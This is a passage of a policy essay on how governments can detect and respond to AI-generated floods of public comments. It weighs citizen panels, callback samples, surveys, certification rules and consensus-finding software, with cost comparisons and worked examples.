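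The usual reply is that the panels only advise. Elected members still decide, and they already take advice from unelected experts and lobbyists. This is a good answer in both East Belgium and Taiwan, but it leads to the opposite complaint, that governments can ignore the advice or use only the parts that suit them.

East Belgium had to choose between these problems at the start. According to a speech by the opposition party Vivant (2019), the experts who designed the scheme preferred to give special status to recommendations backed by 80% of a panel, and to have the panel work with Parliament's lawyers on turning them into law. Parliament chose a weaker rule. Vivant feared that the result would be a very elaborate consultative body, but voted for the scheme. BRF, the German-language public broadcaster, reported that a member of Parliament later told colleagues the process was no mere wish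 list.

The duty to give reasons doesn't make advice binding, but it makes it harder for politicians to drop quietly. It has had some effect. After the first panel, several council members met an official about nursing training, found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and resigned. Politicians then began inviting the council to committee meetings more often. There was no similar quarrel after the second panel, although Parliament refused nine of its recommendations.

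In December 2019, the Brussels regional parliament voted to allow committees of 15 elected members and 45 residents drawn by lot. On these committees, the politicians who have to make the decision hear the same evidence as the residents, but they are practised speakers and could easily dominate the discussion.

The objection matters most when a panel disagrees with a flood of comments, some of which may come from real people. Suppose 20,000 emails oppose a rule and 50 residents drawn by lot support it. The panel may be the better guide to informed opinion, but it does not cancel the objections of the people who really wrote, and it can't tell officials which emails came from them.

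### Who steers the panel

Citizens who are new to a subject depend on whoever organises the meetings. Gebauer and colleagues attended every meeting of East Belgium's first two panels and saw both rely heavily on the moderator and the permanent secretary, the parliamentary employee who runs the scheme. After breaks, the moderator summed up progress, focusing on what the experts had said and largely passing over the members' own points.

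*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* says that the panel chooses its experts. But in the meetings that Gebauer and colleagues watched, both panels took the experts the secretary suggested, nearly all of them based in East Belgium. The pandemic limited who was available, so this may not have been deliberate steering. Still, the choice of experts meant that nobody briefed the members on the Community's powers or existing policies, which helps explain why they recommended nine things that Parliament said already existed.

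Organisers can reduce this influence by having opposing interests approve the briefing material, as the Texas electricity polls did, and by letting members call witnesses from outside the region. Members can also do their own research, and those who did had the most influence on the recommendations.

The control that East Belgium's council has over its topics is harder to protect. It could originally choose them freely, and could take suggestions from the parties, the government or any 100 eligible residents. After five years Parliament dropped the 100-signature requirement, which suggestions had rarely met, and gave its own leadership a formal right to propose topics. According to Pesch, a BRF journalist, the council may choose from three proposals. Velghe and colleagues think this could help if it brings residents in before a policy is settled, but warn that Parliament's control over the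 agenda should be monitored. A government facing a flood of synthetic comments on one bill would be tempted to ask its panel about something else.

### One seat or none

A group that makes up 2% of the population would get one seat on average on a panel of 50, but a purely random draw would leave it with none about 36% of the time. A single member may find it very hard to explain the group's situation to 49 others, and a four-fifths majority can easily outvote that person.

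In Taiwan, the organisers drew people from the region of Kinmen and Matsu, islands close to the Chinese coast, but none of them took part. The ministry shared out the region's weight in the survey among the other regions. This makes the percentages add up, but it replaces the islanders' answers with those of people who live elsewhere.

Organisers could reserve extra seats for an affected group, though the panel would then no longer mirror the population. They can also invite the group's members as witnesses. East Belgium's housing panel heard from a tenant in social housing, who could explain her situation without being drawn by lot. Keeping written comments open also helps.

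Another option is to create a separate body. After the panel on inclusive education, East Belgium's parliament passed a law in 2022 setting up an advisory board for people with disabilities, and the government appointed its members in April 2023.

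## When to switch, to what, and at what price

A panel drawn by lot takes months to set up, but an official whose inbox has just filled with suspect comments may have only days. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan, August 2026) examines what governments do in that situation.

### Friction or capacity

Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search for flooded services in 12 countries, across 13 areas of government ranging from courts and taxes to public consultation. A case qualified only if AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use, demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Of the 2,288 services the search returned, 84 qualified after a human check. Only about a quarter of the 84 involve channels such as consultations, complaints and requests for information,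 and the rest are public services and courts.

The 84 cases show who has publicly blamed AI, not how much AI was involved. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, some of which began to rise before ChatGPT existed. An official who blames AI may be wrong, as New Zealand's minister was about the bots. Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes.

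They divide the possible responses into suppressing demand, mostly by adding friction, and increasing capacity. Governments responded in 56% of the cases:

- In 14 cases (17%) they added friction. Japan, for example, blocked some internet addresses.
- In 21 cases (25%) they introduced AI tools of their own, for example to analyse large numbers of planning comments.
- In 13 cases (15%) they redesigned the service, always in small ways.

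Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to become the default, because an office can impose a fee or a limit within days, while a new identity system takes years. In their data, governments have so far chosen AI tools more often. But the floods so far have caused only moderate strain, and an office in serious trouble would have less time to choose.

Friction deters poorer and less digitally able people most, and may hardly affect a well-funded campaign. A fee of $2 per comment would add $20,000 to the cost of 10,000 fakes, much less than Entergy paid for two crowds, but it might stop a pensioner who has no bank card. Some kinds of friction also lose their effect, as CAPTCHAs have now that software can solve them.

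A survey or panel doesn't make commenting harder for anyone, unlike an in-person attendance rule. It gives officials a second source of opinion, from people who aren't self-selected.

### Ten days and 120,000 sign-ins

Suppose a state legislative committee has 120,000 sign-ins on a tax bill, 110,000 of them against, and must vote in ten days. Some of the people named say they never signed in. Washington State's committees faced something close to this. According to the Washington Senate Republican Caucus, nearly 62,000 opponents signed in during the two days before the Senate hearing.

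The committee can rule out a panel. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed 289 panels, deliberative polls and similar processes that the OECD had collected up to October 2019. Of those with known preparation times, 98% took at least five weeks to prepare, and about half took 12 weeks or more. Recruiting people by a two-stage lottery took three to eight weeks, though organisers can do this while they prepare. The meetings then spread over about five weeks on average.

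A panel would also be a poor fit for the question. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist that advises against public deliberation when an issue needs an immediate response or only a yes or no answer. A committee about to vote on a finished bill needs an immediate yes or no.

Toronto's planning department avoided some of the delay by keeping a standing panel of 28 residents, chosen by lot, who trained for four days and then met for 11 full days between 2015 and 2017 (Česnulaitytė, *Models of representative deliberative processes*). A legislature with a panel like this could ask it what to change in the tax bill and get an answer over two weekends. But lobbyists would know the members' names, and after two years of briefings the members would no longer be typical residents.

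A deliberative poll can't be ready in ten days either, since even Mongolia's hurried one took about three weeks. Nor can a statewide petition. Washington's own repeal campaign submitted more than 511,000 signatures, according to The Center Square's *Poll Finds 67% Of Washington Voters OPPOSE New Income Tax* (2026), and finished less than four months after the governor signed the tax. It then lost the vote, so the signatures were no better a guide to the majority than the sign-ins were.

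The committee has time for a hearing, a callback sample and an ordinary survey, and it should use all three because each provides different information. The callback shows whether the people on the list are real and meant to sign in. Staff could draw 150 names from each side, so that neither can complain that only its supporters are under suspicion. Four five-minute attempts per person would take 100 hours, which three clerks could manage in a week.

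The survey shows what the state as a whole thinks. Fieldwork took eight days for a poll of 800 registered voters for the Mountain States Policy Center (2026), a think tank, and nine for DHM Research's *DHM Pulse Washington Survey* (2026). Neither period includes writing the questions or analysing the results, so the committee would have to start on the first day and probably survey fewer people. A smaller sample would be enough. DHM Research gives a margin of error of 4.0 points for 600 people and 9.8 points for 100, and even 100 people chosen at random would show whether the state is really ten to one against.

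The committee gets the arguments from the hearing. At San Francisco's pace, about 40 people can speak in two hours, and the committee could ask them about any weakness in the bill raised in the written testimony.

If the callback finds mostly real people and the survey finds that most of the state supports the tax, as in effect happened in Washington, the results are compatible and mean that a large minority feels strongly. The committee can then look for what in the bill bothers that minority.

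### What each channel costs

The table compares the options for a statewide decision. The panel and poll sizes are averages from Česnulaitytė, and the panel costs come from Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*. The other figures come from the cases in earlier sections or are estimates.

| Channel | Time needed | Cost | People heard | Who is left out | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person hearing | Days | Officials' time, and speakers' travel | 40 in two hours, about 150 in a day | People at work, caring for someone or far away | Hire a crowd, at roughly $100 to $520 a head |
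| Callback sample | One to two weeks | About 100 hours of clerks' time | 300 of the 120,000 | People who don't answer | Supply contact details that the forger controls |
| Ordinary survey | One to two weeks | Probably tens of thousands of dollars | 400 to 1,200 | People who refuse or can't be reached | Slant the question, or put fake accounts in an online panel |
| Checked petition | Two to four months | Up to 7.50 francs per signature to collect, plus a minute to check | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Anyone not on the roll, and everyone on the other side | Copy real voters' details by hand |
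| Deliberative poll | Three weeks at the fastest, usually months | $60,000 to $85,000 in payments to participants alone | 226 on average | People who can't spare a weekend | Slant the briefing paper or rig the draw |
| Panel drawn by lot | Usually ten weeks or more | €66,600 on average | 34 on average | People missing from the register, and most of those invited | Get many supporters to accept invitations, or steer the choice of experts |

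Panel costs vary widely around the average. A citizens' council, with about 15 people meeting for under two days, averaged €13,000. A full citizens' assembly, which typically has 90 members and meets for almost 19 days, averaged €1.8 million. These averages come from 72 pre-pandemic cases, and the OECD (2023) database has since grown to more than 600. Česnulaitytė expects permanent bodies to cost less per panel than one-off events because nobody has to design the process again.

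On average, a panel costs about €2,000 per member, and a hearing costs the government very little per speaker. But a hearing passes much of its cost to the public. If 40 people each lose half a day's work, they lose 20 working days in total, none of which appears in the committee's budget.

### A survey can be wrong too

A survey is the best quick check on a head count, but Washington's polls on the tax disagreed widely. Westneat's *Guess Who Supports a Millionaires Tax in Washington State* reported an early DHM Research poll that found 61% for the tax and only 29% against. On the day of the Senate hearing, the campaign for the tax published its own poll, which found 60% support, in Invest in Washington Now's *60% of Washingtonians Support Millionaires Tax* (2026). In July, The Center Square's *Washington Voters Oppose Income Tax, Question State Direction* (2026) reported three-to-one opposition.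 Three days later, the same outlet reported 67% against, possibly from the same poll.

The early polls came close to the November vote, but the July figure overstated the opposition by about 25 points. Opinion may have moved in between, but it would have had to swing sharply against the tax and then back again.

The wording of the question may explain more. *Are Washingtonians Finally Ready for a State Income Tax* (Krnacik 2026, DHM Research) found majority support for taxing millionaires but substantial opposition, including from 56% of Democrats, to extending the tax to more people. A question about "the income tax" may make people think of their own pay, while a question about incomes over $1 million doesn't. Many respondents in the July poll believed the state might eventually widen the tax.

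A committee that commissions its own survey should therefore have both sides approve the wording before anyone is called, as Texas did with its briefing papers, and publish the question beside the result. If they can't agree, it can ask half the sample one side's question and the other half the other's. With 600 people, each half has a margin of error of 5.7 points, and a large gap between the halves would mean that opinion depends on how the tax is described.

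### Who decides that it's a flood

In Washington and New Zealand, the politicians who called the comments fake were promoting the bills that the comments opposed. Representative Berg based her claim on a text search, and Seymour had no evidence for his. They did not try to close a comment channel, and they should not have had the power to do so on that evidence.

A large number of comments is not enough evidence to switch either. In 2021, a week after New York published its findings on the net neutrality comments, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* argued that public comments "must not be treated as the same as fraudulent comments". The groups feared that federal guidance would present mass comments as a disruption to be managed. Later claims about bots in New Zealand showed that this fear was reasonable.

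Rules set in advance can separate the question of whether to check from the question of what the check found. Suppose a legislature adopts this rule:

1. Any bill with more than 5,000 sign-ins gets a callback sample. Nobody has to suspect anything.
2. The clerk, or an auditor with no stake in the bill, runs it and publishes the result.
3. The clerk certifies a flood only if more than 10% of the sample must be false, after allowing for sampling error and counting everyone who didn't answer as genuine.

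If 27 of the 150 people sampled on one side deny signing in, at least 18% of the sample is false. Allowing for sampling error, the share for the whole list could be as low as about 12%. That is above the 10% limit, so the clerk certifies. With 18 denials, the low estimate is about 7%, and the clerk doesn't. The limit is arbitrary, but it is much harder to manipulate than a chair's impression.

British freedom of information law lets a public body refuse a request that would cost more than a set limit to answer, or one that is vexatious. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, whether a request is vexatious under the official guidance depends on its burden, motive and value rather than on how somebody produced it. The cost limit works even if the official dislikes the person asking, but that dislike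 can influence a judgement about motive, so a rule for comments should rely only on numbers and callbacks.

Schmitz and colleagues also advise governments to find out in advance which responses are legal. A US agency can't replace written comment with a hearing, for example, and a large Californian council has to keep its telephone line open until 2030.

### A reason to send a flood

If the rule went further and closed the online form after a certified flood, anyone who wanted to limit public comment would have a reason to cause a flood. A developer with an unpopular project could buy 100,000 fake comments for $49,000 at the 2017 price, or write a script and pay almost nothing. Every real opponent who couldn't get to a hearing would then be unable to comment.

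The developer would need fake comments on its own side to win a tally, but to close the channel it would do better to imitate its opponents, because the fakes would then discredit the real comments as well. There seems to be no proven case of this, though the padded count on the federal grant rule may have had that effect.

Officials would have a similar incentive. A minister who expects hostile comments would benefit from any suspicion of bots, and staff could save weeks of reading by certifying a flood.

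Certification should take nothing away from real commenters. The form stays open, the clerk stops publishing the running total, and the offline check goes ahead. Extending the deadline rewards anyone who wants delay, so any extension should be short and the same length every time. If a flood leads only to a survey, the sender has caused the public to be consulted properly.

A determined opponent could still waste the legislature's money by flooding every bill with synthetic comments. The legislature can limit the waste by putting questions about several bills into one survey.

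### Closing the form or adding a check

The case for closing the online channel is strongest when the channel provides only a head count, as sign-ins do. Washington could replace its sign-in form with a regular survey and lose very little information. Many people would feel that the legislature had taken away their voice, and they would be partly right, because a survey can't show that 90,000 people cared enough to fill in a form.

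Written testimony is different because it contains facts, like the ferry nurse's, that hearings and surveys can easily miss.

Keeping the channel open also fits common practice. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* found that organisers of panels and similar processes most often combined them with online calls for submissions (33 cases) and surveys (29 cases). It recommends laws that require deliberation under stated conditions or when enough people sign a petition for it. The petition option would let the public ask for an offline check when officials don't want one.

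Staying open means that staff have to read what arrives, which is often less work than it sounds. In May 2026, supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions, against a previous record of 800. The operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged 94 words, and one person reading 240 words a minute would finish them all in about 24 hours, or three working days. Taking 45 days would mean spending about six minutes on each submission, so most of the time would go on handling them, which software can do.

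### Tools that ignore volume

The Sydney case comes from *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026). Scully and Henderson write for RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes new forms of democratic participation. They oppose friction because it "doesn't distinguish a coordinated bot campaign from a constituent", and want governments to build the capacity to listen to everyone. They propose a trial in five to ten volunteer congressional offices from both parties, using software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree.

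Software of this kind usually shows people short statements and asks whether they agree. It groups participants who answer alike, then ranks the statements by their support across groups. In Polis, a well-known open-source example, a statement's main score is roughly the product of the agreement rates in each group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in another scores 0.09, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36.

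Scully and Henderson conclude that volume adds no influence, because ten thousand letters saying the same thing count as one view from one group. They acknowledge that a cheat could invent people who disagree about everything except the point at issue, and they rely on "provenance checks" to catch them. The ferry example shows how much depends on those checks. Suppose 1,000 islanders take part, of whom 600 usually favour better services and 400 usually favour lower spending.

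| Statement and attack | Agree, services group | Agree, spending group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a smaller boat at 10 p.m. | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Drop the 10 p.m. sailing | 10% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Drop it, after 10,000 fakes join the spending group | 10% | 99% | 0.10 |
| Drop it, after 400 fakes join the services group | 46% | 80% | 0.37 |

Ten thousand fakes that copy the people who already agree barely move the score, so Scully and Henderson are right about crude volume. But 400 fakes that answer like the services group on everything except the sailing put the cut at the top of the list. If they also reject the smaller boat, 211 are enough. In a plain count of the same islanders, where 380 favour the cut and 620 oppose it, it would take 241 fakes to swing the result.

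In this example, the tool is slightly easier to cheat than a tally. The numbers are invented, and a tool with more groups would take more work to fool. But a script can easily copy a group's answers, especially if the results are public, and a language model could guess them. The tool's ranking is meaningful only if the participants are real, so it belongs after an identity login or a callback and can't replace them.

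The tools also need people to react to several statements. A letter to a member of Congress usually gives one opinion on one subject, which doesn't show whom the writer disagrees with on other subjects. A sign-in gives even less information. Either the software would have to guess each person's group from a single message, or the office would have to ask people more questions, which would make it harder to take part.

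The tools could be very useful among verified people, though. They would have shown Washington's committee whether any change to the bill appealed to both sides, which neither 120,000 sign-ins nor a yes-or-no survey can show.

Reading for facts needs a different kind of capacity. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) cites a revision of the federal limit on fine-particle air pollution that took three years and 700,000 comments to change a single number. He would let agencies use AI on masses of comments if they document each system's purpose, tests and versions, and he would have courts defer to agencies that audit their tools properly. An agency could run one such audit by mixing in 300 test comments, each containing a known fact. If the software reported all 300 facts, the agency could say with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of similar facts.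 The test comments would have to be as varied as real ones, and staff would still have to check whether the reported facts were true.
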